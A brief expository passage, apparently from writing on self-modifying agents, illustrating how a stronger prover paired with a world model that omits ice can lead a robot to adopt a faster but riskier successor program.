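A better prover can make false premises more dangerous. Suppose a robot's world model leaves out ice. With a weak prover, the robot may never prove that any successor is better, so it keeps its cautious original program. With a stronger prover, it may find a successor that takes corners faster, prove that this saves time on every road in the model, and adopt it, even though the new program could skid on real roads in winter.
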